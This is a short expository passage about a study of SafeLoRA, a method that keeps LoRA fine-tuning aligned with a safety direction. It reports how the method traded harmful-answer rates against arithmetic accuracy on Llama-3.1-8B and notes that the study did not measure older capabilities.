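Separation can still reduce accuracy on the new task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts LoRA's changes to fit a direction associated with safety. On arithmetic, its safest version reduced Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5% but lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another version reached 3.2% harmful answers with 67.8% accuracy, so most of the lost accuracy came from the choice of settings. Like most studies of protective methods, this one measured the new skill but not the older capabilities that training might also have damaged.
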